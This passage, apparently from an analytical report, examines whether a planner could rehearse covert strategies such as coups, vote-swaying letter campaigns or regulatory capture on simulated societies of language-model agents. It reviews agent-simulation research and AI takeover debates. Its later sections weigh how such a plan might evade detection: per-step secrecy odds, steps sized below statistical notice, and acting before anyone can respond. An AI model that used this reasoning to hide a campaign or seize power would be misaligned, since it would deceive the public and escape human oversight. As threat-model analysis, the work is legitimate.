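They used quarterly counts of different kinds of attack from 1968 to 1988. Their equations let the number of attacks of each kind depend on the recent numbers of every kind, and added a term that switched on when a new policy began. This allowed them to see whether a policy that reduced one kind of attack was followed by more of another. They examined six policies, including these:

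| Policy | What fell | What rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports, from January 1973 | Aircraft hijackings and incidents involving diplomats | Kidnappings, sieges with hostages, assassinations |
| Stronger defences at US embassies, from 1976 | Sieges with hostages | Assassinations |
| The Reagan administration's "get tough" laws of 1984 and raid on Libya in 1986 | Nothing in the long run | Attacks on US and British interests, for some months after the raid |

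The economist William Landes showed in 1978 that hijackings fell sharply after airports installed metal detectors. This was a success against hijacking, but Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) explain in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that a kidnapping can also bring a group ransom, freed prisoners and publicity, and that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties. Similarly, fewer attacks on diplomats took place inside embassy grounds and more took place outside them.

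Enders explained the study's reasoning in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. If one kind of attack becomes more costly, he said, "rational terrorists will substitute into other similar types". A planner who knows what its opponents want can use this forecast to list the other ways they could get it and expect them to switch to the most similar ones.

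The list won't always be right, though. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, point out that research on ordinary crime finds that such switching is far from inevitable, and that preventing one crime often reduces others that nobody was targeting. The metal detectors may have had this effect too, since incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings. But the detectors probably didn't cause the whole change. In February 1973, a month after they became standard, Cuba, where hijackers had often fled, agreed with the United States to return or prosecute them.

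Some hijackers found a way past the detectors instead of switching to other kinds of hostage-taking. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe hijackings between 1978 and 1981 by people with plastic guns, or with bottles of liquid that they claimed was flammable. The switch to other hostage-taking had shown up within three years of the detectors' arrival, but these hijackings began only after about five. A government that evaluated the policy in 1976 would therefore have seen the switch and missed the later hijackings.

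The raid on Libya shows retaliation on a shorter timescale. American aircraft bombed the country in April 1986, ten days after a bombing in a Berlin discotheque that Washington blamed on the Libyan government. Attacks on American and British interests jumped during the next three months and returned to their earlier average in about a year. Britain was a target because some of the planes had taken off from its bases. An analyst could have expected some backlash, and might even have guessed that Britain would face it too, but the earlier figures gave little basis for estimating its size.

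### The fourth plane

Before 11 September 2001, hijackers had mostly wanted money, asylum or the release of prisoners, so American airlines trained their crews to cooperate until the plane had landed. The men who seized four airliners that morning relied on this cooperation, but needed it only until they reached their targets.

The first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46. The fourth, United Airlines Flight 93, had taken off more than 25 minutes late, and its hijackers took over at 9:28, according to the 9/11 Commission. Passengers who phoned their families learned what had happened in New York. At 9:57 they attacked the hijackers, who crashed the plane into a field in Pennsylvania six minutes later, well short of Washington.

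Like earlier hijacked passengers, these passengers wanted to survive. They had learned that sitting still would no longer save them, and it took them about half an hour to drop a rule that had held for decades. Lucas described this kind of change, in which people keep the same aims but adopt a new decision rule. A model fitted to past hijackings would have predicted cooperation, while someone who reasoned from the passengers' aims and knew what they had heard would have predicted a fight. Nobody could have predicted the timing by either method, because it depended on a late departure and a few phone calls.

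People were still following the new rule in December 2001, when passengers and crew on a flight from Paris to Miami overpowered a man who was trying to light a bomb in his shoe.

The government took longer to respond, and the delay depended on what each response required. Within about an hour of the first crash, the aviation authority ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. The bombing of Afghanistan, where the leaders of al-Qaeda were based, began after 26 days. A law that put a new federal agency in charge of airport security took ten weeks. Airlines had until April 2003, 19 months after the attacks, to finish fitting stronger cockpit doors, although the weakness of the old doors had been obvious since the first day.

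Recent history would have been a poor guide to the scale of American retaliation for the September 11 attacks in 2001. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, the United States fired missiles at sites in Afghanistan and Sudan on a single day. It did not respond militarily after the group attacked an American warship in 2000. A forecast based on these cases might have correctly predicted some use of force, but hardly a twenty-year war. The 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000 people, far more than either earlier attack, so a forecaster would have had to extrapolate well beyond any response on record.

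Terrorism may have shifted again afterwards, toward domestic attacks. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler count just over three domestic attacks for every international one between 1970 and 2000, and more than twelve between 2005 and 2020. Tighter borders would raise this ratio, but so would civil wars and political changes inside the countries concerned, and we can't separate these causes using the ratio alone.

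### What a planner could have foreseen

In most of these cases, a careful planner could have predicted the direction of the reaction from what people already wanted. People with something at stake resist a message more after a warning. Terrorists who can't take hostages on planes look for them elsewhere, and a company that discovers secret accounts on its website removes them. The exceptions are people who care little or have heard only that a message is coming. A warning may have no effect on them, or may even move them towards the message.

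The timing of reactions was predictable mainly after discovery, and mainly where a procedure or physical task determined how long they took. A company can ban accounts in a day, a legislature needs weeks even in an emergency, and replacing the doors on thousands of aircraft takes more than a year. A planner could roughly estimate such delays, which matter a great deal to a strategy that might be finished before the slower defences are ready. The timing of the terrorists' adaptation could not be estimated this way, because it depended on when somebody thought of a new method.

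The direction and timing of a government's first large decision after an unprecedented attack do not seem predictable in any detail. The government may retaliate at once, wait, or act against a third party that lent the attacker its airfields, and its response may be on a scale far outside anything it has done before. A simulation can generate many such responses, but past cases give the planner little reason to assign one a probability of 5% and another 50%.

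The date of discovery is even harder to predict. On Reddit, thousands of people read the AI's comments over several months, and learned that an AI had written them only when the researchers chose to reveal it. On Flight 93, the passengers worked out the hijackers' plan after a few phone calls. A planner could simulate its campaign a thousand times, with exposure on a different day in each run, and learn how much damage exposure would do at every stage. But it would still have to guess how likely exposure was on each day.

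## Whether language-model populations escape the critique

The passengers on Flight 93 heard the news from New York, thought about it and stopped cooperating with the hijackers. An equation fitted to past hijackings cannot take in such news, but a language model can read it and write out reasoning much like the passengers'. Planners who simulate people with language models hope this ability exempts their simulations from Lucas's argument.

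Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, make the claim directly. They argue that these agents are less open to the Lucas critique than earlier simulations, because they can reason flexibly about a changed environment instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. The claim takes up a few sentences of a long paper, which mostly recommends such agents as a cheap way to explore ideas before collecting data from people. (Horton advises the AI company Anthropic, and all three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.)

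One of their experiments shows the kind of adaptation they have in mind. They asked 43 language models to play an employer hiring a dishwasher. One applicant had a year's experience and asked for between $12 and $17 an hour, while the other had none and asked for $13. In half the scenarios, a minimum wage raised any lower request to $15. The minimum wage increased the average experience of the workers hired by about three months if the prompt stated the usual wage and one month if it didn't. Horton had earlier found a similar shift among real employers in an online labour market.

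Nobody programmed this response, but it is easy to find. Once both applicants cost $15, the experienced one costs nothing extra, so choosing him requires hardly any knowledge of people. The models did worse when the answer depended on what people care about. In games where one player divides money between two, models without instructions about their motives chose quite differently from the human participants, even though the original study was almost certainly in their training data.

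Horton and colleagues then gave each agent one of three motives: its own payoff, the total payoff or equality. They chose the mix of agents that best matched human choices in six simple games, then tested that mix on more complicated games. The average squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for agents without motives. This resembles how economists look for policy-invariant parameters, since it fixes people's aims and lets their behaviour follow from them. However, the best mix differed between language models, with no equality-minded agents for three of the four and 10% for the fourth. The human players were the same each time, so the mix must partly reflect the model.

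### Learning agents and tax games

Simulated people could revise their own behaviour before chatbots existed. In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng's team at the software company Salesforce published in *Science Advances* in 2022, agents gather materials, build houses and trade in a small virtual world while a planner sets their income tax. The agents and the planner both learn by trial and error. The agents relearn how to behave under each new tax, so the simulation does not hold behaviour fixed in the way Lucas criticised. Some agents learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low earnings, a tactic the designers had not programmed.

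But these agents learn to maximise a reward that the designers wrote. The result shows how reward maximisers would respond to the tax, and people may respond differently. *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran agents based on the AI Economist in its own simulated economy, and unemployment stayed at around 46%.

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, rebuilt the tax game with language models as both the workers and the planner. They drew the skills of 100 workers from American census data and gave each worker a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who resents taxes. The workers choose how many hours to work. At the start of each "tax year" of 128 steps, the planner can move each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. Once the workers' behaviour had stabilized, the planner's tax schedule produced 93%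 more social welfare, by the simulation's own measure, than the actual American schedule. A systematic search around the planner's schedule found one that produced 114% more than the American schedule.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers vote on who should be planner, and argue that elections mitigate the Lucas critique because the rules can then evolve with the economy. This seems to mistake the problem, because changing the rules more often gives people more to respond to. The better answer to Lucas in their simulation is that workers choose their hours again under each tax. But the workers follow hints in the prompt, such as that working less has just made them worse off, and a formula determines whether they are worse off. As in the AI Economist, the designers assumed the deep parameters.

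The simulated workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax, and Karten and colleagues measured welfare only after this adjustment. This is reasonable for a tax meant to last for decades, but a planner attempting a coup would care most about the adjustment period. Other limits Karten and colleagues list are that workers' skills never change, their labour responds instantly within a tax year, and every result comes from a single small model with American tax brackets.

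Making more agents adaptive doesn't necessarily improve a simulation's predictions. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulated China's bulk purchasing of medicines with agents that learn by trial and error. An earlier simulation let only the drug companies adapt, while this one also let the government and hospitals adapt. The government's median simulated welfare rose by 27%, but agreement with the historical list of winning suppliers rose only from 0.784 to 0.790, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

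### What has to stay the same

In Lucas's equation, the numbers θ that describe people's behaviour depend on the policy rule λ. A language-model agent can change its behaviour when λ changes, so it avoids the error of holding θ fixed, but it still has to change as people do.

Let h(λ) be the share of real people who comply under policy λ, and m(λ) the share of simulated people who do. The planner wants to know the effect of moving from the present policy λ₀ to a new one, λ₁. The simulated effect differs from the real one by

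[m(λ₁) − h(λ₁)] − [m(λ₀) − h(λ₀)]

A simulation can be wrong about the level of compliance and still be right about the effect of changing a policy, as long as its error is the same under the old and new policies. Calibration removes the error under the old policy but gives no information about the error under the new one. The match between the model's reasoning and people's has to stay the same when the policy changes, and only evidence can show whether it does.

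Suppose 80% of officials carry out ordinary instructions, and the planner calibrates the simulation to match. A usurper then takes over, and compliance drops to 40% in reality but only to 65% in the simulation. The simulated officials respond to the change of ruler, but much less than the real ones do.

An error in this direction is plausible because companies train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable. Most people are also fairly agreeable in quiet times, so an agent who cooperates only when it is worthwhile looks the same in the records as one who always cooperates. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example in which a policy raises the share of people who believe cooperation is worthwhile from a quarter to three quarters. Real people cooperate only if they believe this, so their cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. The simulated people hold the same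 beliefs but cooperate regardless, so their cooperation doesn't change.

The model learned its reasoning from text that people wrote under past conditions, so Lucas's objection still applies indirectly. But that text covers far more regimes than any economist's data. It describes occupations, revolutions, bank runs and exposed frauds in many countries, and if people reason about these in similar ways everywhere, the model's match with human behaviour could carry over to new cases. However, people wrote much of the text after the events, and those who resisted a dictator are probably more likely to publish memoirs than those who went along. Horton and colleagues acknowledge a related worry, that models learn from what people say and not from what they do. They reply that much of the text records real decisions, or people explaining privately how they would handle a situation.

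Horton and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on the routes of New York taxis. The model predicted the drivers' turns very accurately. Yet the street map implied by its predictions left out real streets and included imaginary ones, and the model did far worse once the researchers added detours. A change of regime is like a detour, and the model's accuracy before the detours would not have warned a user of the decline. Horton and colleagues answer that it is unclear whether the most capable models have this weakness, and that an agent can get by without a perfect map if it has good general instructions, such as to stop at stop signs. That works for driving, where the instructions are known, but nobody has a comparable list for an official deciding whether to obey a usurper.

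### Reasoning or remembering

Liu and colleagues tested something close to a change of regime in EconAI, a simulated American economy whose households and firms run on GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. The only change was that, from March 2020 onwards, every agent's prompt included the news that the United States had declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Unemployment jumped, fell only part of the way back, and was still higher at the end of 2021 than in a run without the news. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned saving more and finding other sources of income.

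Liu and colleagues conclude that a sentence in a prompt is enough to cause a large shock in a simulated economy, and they didn't aim for exact numbers. However, the experiment is seriously flawed as a test of foresight, because GPT-4o mini's training data run to late 2023 and so cover the layoffs, the closed restaurants and the slow recovery. A model with no ability to predict how households respond to an emergency could have produced the jump by reproducing the pattern of 2020 from its training data.

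An invented emergency would help distinguish between the two explanations. For instance, the agents could be told of a disease that leaves shops open but keeps a tenth of the workforce at home for a year, so that employers compete for staff. If unemployment jumped as it did for COVID-19, the agents would be repeating a familiar story. If unemployment fell, they would at least be using the facts they were given.

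Horton and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on a well-known survey question about whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions that changed the goods, the place or the event, such as bread before a holiday, and ten more designed to draw different answers. Left-leaning agents still judged the price rises less fair than right-leaning agents did, apart from some small differences in the translations. The agents were therefore not just repeating a memorised answer about snow shovels, though they may have been applying a stereotype about politics. Horton and colleagues don't think all memorising is bad, since a student can use a memorised general principle to solve new problems.

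SOCIOVERSE2 directly compares language-model agents with fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues started with Chicago's pattern of racial segregation in the 2010 census, moved 15% of households at random, and let the simulated households relocate. They measured segregation by the share of one group that would have to move for the two groups to be evenly spread. For Black and white residents, this share was 0.835 in the census and 0.716 after the random moves, and the agents raised it to 0.782. A hand-written rule came closer to the census, at 0.839, but unlike the agents, it made Asian and white residents more segregated than they really were. When the researchers removed race from the prompts, Black–white segregation fell further instead of recovering, so the agents had been using the information about race.

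This is a point in favour of reasoning agents over simple rules. But the households' profiles came from the same census that served as the target, and the agents only had to return to an earlier pattern. A planner needs to know where people will go when there is no earlier pattern to return to.

### Knowing the answer and simulating it

*Bias Cascade*, by Zheng and colleagues, introduces REFLEX, a benchmark that tests whether simulated groups respond to a change as real groups did. Its 30 experiments draw on classic studies of human groups, on subjects such as punishment, voting, bargaining and the spread of information. The researchers run each simulation under two or more conditions that differ in one social factor, then compare the direction of the effect with the human finding. They also describe each experiment to the same model and ask it to predict the direction without simulating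 anyone.

The score is the share of runs with the right direction minus the share with the opposite one, so guessing scores about zero. All eight models were much better at predicting the effect than at simulating it. The best, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 for prediction and 0.453 for simulation. Its simulations showed the right direction in 66% of runs, the opposite direction in 21%, and no effect in the rest. The other models scored between 0.140 and 0.307 for simulation.

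Part of the model's advantage over the simulated society may come from memory, because a model trained on accounts of a classic study can reproduce its result when given a description of the study. The simulated participants saw neither the study's title nor the expected effect. But giving the agents the model's own prediction raised the score only to 0.520, and doubling the number of agents produced the same score. Both improvements could be due to chance. A planner would have predicted the results of these 30 experiments better by asking the model directly than by simulating a society with it.

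Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that accumulate when agents interact. In a simple example, two people each choose A or B at random and then choose again, hoping to match. The first person always repeats her choice. If the second person can't see it, he repeats his own, and they match half the time. If he can see it, a real person copies it and they always match, but a simulated person picks the other option and they never match. In both populations, each person chooses A half the time in every round. A planner who compared only individual choices would therefore find a perfect fit, even though letting people see each other's choices makes matches more common among real people and less common among simulated ones.

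The results are consistent with this explanation. Simulations did worse when more steps separated the change from the outcome, and experiments that depended on strategic expectations were among those with the most steps. The pattern appeared only in runs where the model had predicted the right direction. Simulated markets and workplaces scored 0.533 on average, but networks and communication scored 0.011, no better than guessing. A campaign of letters that voters discuss with their neighbours belongs in the networks and communication group. These differences are uncertain because there were only 30 experiments. The benchmark also tests only the direction of effects, so a simulation could pass with an effect ten times too large.

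Simulated individuals can also be inaccurate when nothing changes. In a 2025 mega-study, Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared Americans with digital twins built from each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged about 0.2. Hewitt and colleagues found much higher correlations, but for the average effects of messages, which are easier to predict than individual answers.

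Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's, and that the twins did better for participants who were educated, well off and politically moderate. For a planner this may be worse than the low correlation, because the people who first notice a campaign, or who refuse an order that everyone else obeys, are unusual. A simulated population with too few of them could match the average response and still react too late.

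### How deeply simulated opponents think

In Nagel's guessing game, most people thought only a step or two ahead. The 11–20 money request game, which the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, measures how many steps ahead people think more cleanly. Each of two players asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20, someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, and each further step lowers the request by one. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, 12% of students asked for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17.

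In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Yuan Gao, Dokyun Lee and colleagues had a range of language models play the game. Nearly all the methods they tried failed to reproduce the distribution of human choices, and most models stopped reasoning earlier than people do. The failures varied with the language of the prompt, the role the model played and the safeguards its developer had added, so there was no single cause that a planner could correct for.

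Better reasoning might not solve this. In equilibrium, each player should ask for 15 or 16 half the time, because lower requests become worthwhile when the other player is also thinking hard. Only 7% of the students asked for either amount, so a model that worked out the equilibrium would also be a poor stand-in for them. As models improve, simulated opponents could go from reasoning less than people do to reasoning more, and match them only briefly.

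A planner can instead tell the agents how to think and adjust the mix of instructions until the results match human data, as Horton and colleagues did with motives. In a preregistered experiment reported in 2025, Manning and Horton found that agents tuned on a few games predicted people's first moves in 1,500 new games better, on average, than either equilibrium theory or untuned agents. This is the best evidence so far that a match between simulated and human reasoning can carry over to new situations. But the games were short, with stated payoffs, and the agents predicted only the first move. Tuning agents to match calm volunteers also doesn't establish how far ahead a frightened cabinet will think.

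### The same act for different reasons

A simulated person can do exactly what the real one does, but for a different reason. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) gives the example of two people who stay home from a protest. One thought about going but feared that his employer would punish him, and the other never considered it. Their behaviour is identical, so comparing a simulation with attendance records cannot show whether it has the right reason for a person's absence.

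The two people behave differently when conditions change. If the protest grows until employers can no longer punish everyone, the first person joins it and the second still stays home. Timur Kuran, a political scientist whose work Kim and Boggust draw on, used this kind of hidden opposition to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody. A simulation calibrated on East German behaviour in 1988 could have fitted perfectly with either contented or frightened citizens, but only the frightened ones would have protested in large numbers a year later.

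Kim and Boggust therefore propose to judge simulations by whether the agents' reasons, as well as their actions, match those of the people they represent. Researchers would record each situation, the agent's reasoning and its action, and ask members of the real population whether the reasoning is what they would expect. How to measure the match is an open problem. A model's written reasoning may not be what led to its decision. People don't fully know their own reasons either, and may hide the ones they know. Under a government that punishes dissent, it may be impossible to get honest survey answers about why people stay home.

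One method Kim and Boggust suggest is to change a single reason and see whether the action changes with it. A planner could tell the agent who fears his employer that he has just retired from his job. If he still stays home and still talks about his employer, the fear never affected what he did in the simulation.

### When the layout of a prompt changes the result

A simulation's result may also depend on details that mean nothing to the simulated people. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Every agent had the same personality, that of a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage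 points lower when the personality was written as bullet points than when it was written as a paragraph.

The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only about one point with DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in moral language also raised cooperation, while changing how agents saw the history of earlier rounds made little difference. In REFLEX, GLM-5.3's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on the wording of a general instruction. Researchers could hardly have predicted which of these details would matter, or for which model.

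Ye and colleagues call for audits that vary such details systematically. An audit covers changes to the simulation itself, such as who meets whom, what the agents remember and which model plays them, as well as changes in presentation that should make no difference. More ambitious claims need broader audits, and claims about a policy's effects need the broadest, so a planner should do the most thorough audit before acting on a rehearsal. Otherwise, a search through thousands of strategies may pick one that succeeds only because of formatting, such as the use of bullet points.

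Passing an audit shows only that a result is stable. DeepSeek's agents behaved almost identically whether they were described in paragraphs or bullet points, but they may have been consistently unlike people. Several models could also agree because they learned from similar text. Failing an audit is more informative, because a result that changes with the layout depends on something that has no counterpart in the real population.

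### A forecast registered before the rules change

The most informative test would use a simulation to predict how people respond to a real change of policy regime that occurs after the language model's training data ends. The researchers would publish the forecast, prompts and settings before the change took effect, so that they couldn't adjust them later. They would also register rival forecasts from a statistical model that holds behaviour fixed, from human experts, and from the same language model when simply asked what will happen. If the simulation did no better than the fixed-behaviour model, its agents' ability to reason would not have improved the forecast.

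Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which took effect on 10 December 2025, would have been a good opportunity to test such a forecast. A team could have simulated Australian families with a model trained on data up to mid-2025 and predicted how many children would borrow a parent's account, disguise their location, move to an app outside the ban or give up. The training data would have included the public debate about the law but nothing about its results. A planner rehearsing an open strategy would be in the same position.

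No published test appears to meet all these conditions. The models could not have memorised the unpublished experiments that Hewitt and colleagues used or Manning and Horton's new games, but neither study tested a change in the rules under which people live. Zhang and colleagues came closer by forecasting real outcomes that affect a whole economy. They forecast indices of consumer confidence and business activity for months after their model's training data ended. But one month usually resembles the last, and as Lucas argued, good short-run forecasts are no evidence about a different policy.

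A simulation might predict one reform correctly by luck, so a single success would prove little. Testing it on a dozen reforms of different kinds would show how accuracy falls as the change becomes less familiar. Even then, accuracy on lawful reforms that a government announces in advance would be a limited guide to accuracy on a covert attack. Horton and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical procedure can guarantee accuracy in a new setting without a correct causal model.

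### Populations with AI advisers

Real people will increasingly use AI systems. A voter who gets an odd letter from a neighbour can photograph it and ask a chatbot whether it looks genuine, and an official can ask whether an order is lawful. A simulation that simulates only people leaves these systems out, and records of how people behaved before they had AI will understate how quickly they can check a claim.

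In one respect, advisers are easier to simulate than people. A planner who can get access to the chatbot that voters use can give it the letter thousands of times and read its replies. But the company behind the chatbot can update it overnight or give it access to the day's news. The company may also notice that a hundred thousand customers have asked about almost the same letter, which no single voter could know.

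A shared adviser also makes people's reactions less independent. Suppose that a referendum would get 48% without the letters and 54% with them, and that 70% of the voters whom the letters would sway consult the same chatbot before deciding. If it raises no doubts, the referendum passes with 54%. If it calls the letters fake and those voters ignore them, the letters add only 1.8 points and the referendum fails with 49.8%. A planner who thinks the two answers equally likely might report an average of 51.9%, a narrow win that would not happen in either case. If millions of voters decided separately, their unexpected choices would mostly cancel out, but here one chatbot's answer decides the result.

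## When the objection loses force

A strategy can succeed even if real people would respond to it differently from simulated ones. The objection to testing strategies on simulated societies has three premises: the planner fits the simulation to past behaviour, behaviour depends on what people believe others are doing to them, and carrying out the strategy changes those beliefs. A planner can deny one of these premises, or accept all three and argue that people will change their behaviour too late to affect the result, or that their behaviour won't affect it at all.

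### Nobody notices

The Lucas critique assumes that carrying out a strategy changes people's beliefs, and this assumption fails while the strategy is secret. Secrecy can last for months, as it did for the AI accounts on Reddit.

But a plan stays secret only if every step passes unnoticed. If a plan has 20 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of passing unnoticed, the whole plan has a 67% chance of staying secret. To keep the risk of exposure to 1%, each step would need a 99.95% chance. In practice the steps are not independent. Somebody who notices one oddity will look harder for others, while a method that has fooled everyone once will probably fool them again.

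Hiding the planner's identity isn't enough either. Voters may start ignoring their neighbours' letters without suspecting a plot, so the planner also has to keep people from reacting to the strategy's effects. A plan to take over a government must eventually become public, because officials can't obey an authority they have never heard of. Secrecy can protect the preparations but not the last step. Secrecy works better for narrower aims, such as getting a regulation changed, where the planner may never have to be revealed.

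### The matter is over before anyone can respond

Another planner might expect people to find out and change their behaviour, but only after it has achieved its goal. All three premises then hold, but the strategy only has to work against the old behaviour, which is what the planner tested it on.

Governments use speed this way. Britain devalued the pound on a Saturday in November 1967, when the currency markets were closed, so nobody could sell pounds at the old rate after hearing the news. But many traders had guessed that a devaluation was coming, and the Bank of England spent a large part of its reserves buying their pounds on the Friday. Even a fast strategy needs preparation, which people can notice before the strategy starts.

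The planner also has to act faster than any response that could defeat it, and the fastest may come from people with no official role, like the passengers who fought back on Flight 93.

The result also has to last. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and declared themselves in charge. Crowds gathered at the Russian parliament, troops did not storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters had moved quickly, but governing requires people to keep obeying after they have had time to think. Speed is more useful when nobody can reverse the result, as with a destroyed archive.

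### Steps too small to change beliefs

A planner can also try to keep each step within what people regard as normal, as in Leeper and Zha's modest interventions. This works only if no single step changes people's beliefs. It could still fail if people notice that the steps add up to a larger change.

How long it takes to detect a strategy depends on how much the outcome varies by chance. Suppose a company wants a large regulator to hire people sympathetic to it. The number of such hires varies by chance from month to month, with a standard deviation of 4, and the company arranges one extra hire each month. After n months there are n extra hires, and the standard deviation of the total is 4√n. After 64 months, the 64 extra hires are twice the standard deviation of 32, which is about where a statistician would start to suspect something other than chance.

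If the company adds only one person every two months, the total takes 256 months to become equally suspicious, by which time the company has made 128 extra hires. Smaller steps therefore let a patient planner go further, but going twice as far takes four times as long. Over the more than 21 years in this example, governments will change and the simulated population will go out of date. Each extra month also gives somebody another chance to reveal the plan.

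### The response makes no difference

Some strategies might succeed however people respond. The planner can then accept that people will change their behaviour without having to predict how, just as an engineer who builds a high enough flood wall doesn't have to predict when the flood will come.

The weaker version of this condition is a safety margin. If a simulated referendum campaign wins 65% of the vote, and exposure has never reduced a similar campaign's share by more than eight points, the planner might expect to win even if somebody exposes the campaign. But the eight-point figure comes from past campaigns, and the next one may provoke a reaction that none of them did.

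The strong version requires a strategy that no reply can defeat, and a planner can't know it has one without a complete list of possible replies. Rehearsal would also contribute little to such a strategy's success, because a planner that can win whatever everyone else does already has overwhelming power. The objection applies to the earlier period, when the planner was gaining that power and others could still resist.

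### Correcting course

A planner that watches events and adjusts doesn't need its first forecast to be right. It can accept the objection's conclusion that results from a simulated society may not carry over to a real one, because it doesn't rely on those results.

Adjusting a strategy as people respond to it requires quick and accurate information about their responses, steps that the planner can reverse, and some means of acting after a mistake. An exposed planner may have none of these. Reddit banned the researchers' accounts within days, and a government that has discovered a plot may behave normally until it is ready to make arrests.

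A planner that corrects its strategy using real people's responses also loses part of the benefit of rehearsing in simulation, where it could make mistakes in private. The people it now practises on can learn from the same events.

Rehearsal could still help by building skill. A pilot in a flight simulator learns how to handle an engine failure without learning when one will happen. A planner could likewise rehearse many ways people might react and prepare a response to each. But people, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently because the planner has practised, and the planner's skill will transfer only if their real reactions resemble at least some of the simulated ones.

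### Does power require prediction?

There is a wider dispute about how far correcting course can replace foresight. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can foresee. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere predicts the weather worse than historical averages do.

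Suppose that uncertainty about a system doubles every week, and that a plan fails once the uncertainty is ten times its original size. The forecast is then good enough for 3.3 weeks. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely adds only another 3.3 weeks, and a further tenfold improvement adds the same.

Researchers can sometimes predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting particular events, as climate scientists do. But Heninger and Johnson point out that in some systems the statistics change unpredictably, and that others settle into different patterns depending on how they start. Societies may have both problems. A revolution changes the usual patterns of behaviour, and officials who copy one another may all obey or all refuse.

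Heninger and Johnson also think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, so that even a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely over the long term. This is speculative, because single neurons can behave chaotically but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole does. A planner who needs 54% of a large electorate can also tolerate a lot of unpredictability in each voter.

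Commenters on the essay replied that an intelligent agent can steer outcomes without having to forecast them. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for long, but keeps the ball where they can control the next shot. One commenter suggested asking an AI system for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another noted that people are already easy for other people to manipulate. In the example with doubling uncertainty, a planner that measures the system every week and corrects any error never faces more than twice the original uncertainty, however long the plan lasts.

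But steering works only while the planner keeps intervening. If it loses contact with the system, it is back to 3.3 weeks. Another commenter added that opponents who react faster can cancel a push with much less intelligence than it took to plan. They can also make themselves hard to steer by making some decisions at random, as Holmes does. The replies show that unpredictability alone is weak protection, but not that a planner could steer a society in secret, because repeated intervention gives people more to notice.

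In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but doubts that humans are close to them. His evidence includes "superforecasters", the best performers in a large forecasting tournament, whose predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. He thinks no single plan for world conquest could cover every contingency, but that an AI system could adapt to new situations faster than its opponents, as strong players of most games do without knowing the winning moves in advance. He concludes that an AI system could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks.

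Sotala describes a forecasting task similar to the one a planner would face. A professor used three variables to forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. His forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had said it would. He could add the government's caution to his next model, but a planner with only one attempt would learn about it too late.

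Sotala explains that experts become good at judging situations when they get quick, clear feedback on many similar cases, which intelligence analysts rarely get. Rehearsal would provide plenty of feedback, but it would come from simulated people. Sotala acknowledges that an AI system needs outside data to check whether its model of people is accurate, and he thinks it could get much of this data from recorded conversations online. Those are records of past behaviour, so the Lucas critique applies to them too.

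In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that greater intelligence helps less as plans get longer, because the behaviour of many interacting people soon becomes unpredictable to everyone. They expect AI to have a much larger advantage in engineering, where people can judge each piece of work when it is finished, than in leading a company or country. They also note that AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try a different move, which nobody can do in the real world. Rehearsal in a simulated society is an attempt to make that possible, but it works only to the extent that the simulated society matches the real one.

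The essay's evidence from Swedish army tests is weak. Men who later ran large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored about 1.2 above. But companies choose their leaders for many reasons besides test scores, and differences among people are poor evidence about a system far outside the human range. A reader of the essay objected that an AI system would need only one long-range plan that gave it a decisive advantage. The reader is right, but the system would also have to recognise that plan before trying it.

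### What AI forecasters can do

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that much of the error in both tasks is unavoidable and that trained people already perform near the limit. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, argues that events have falsified these predictions or soon will.

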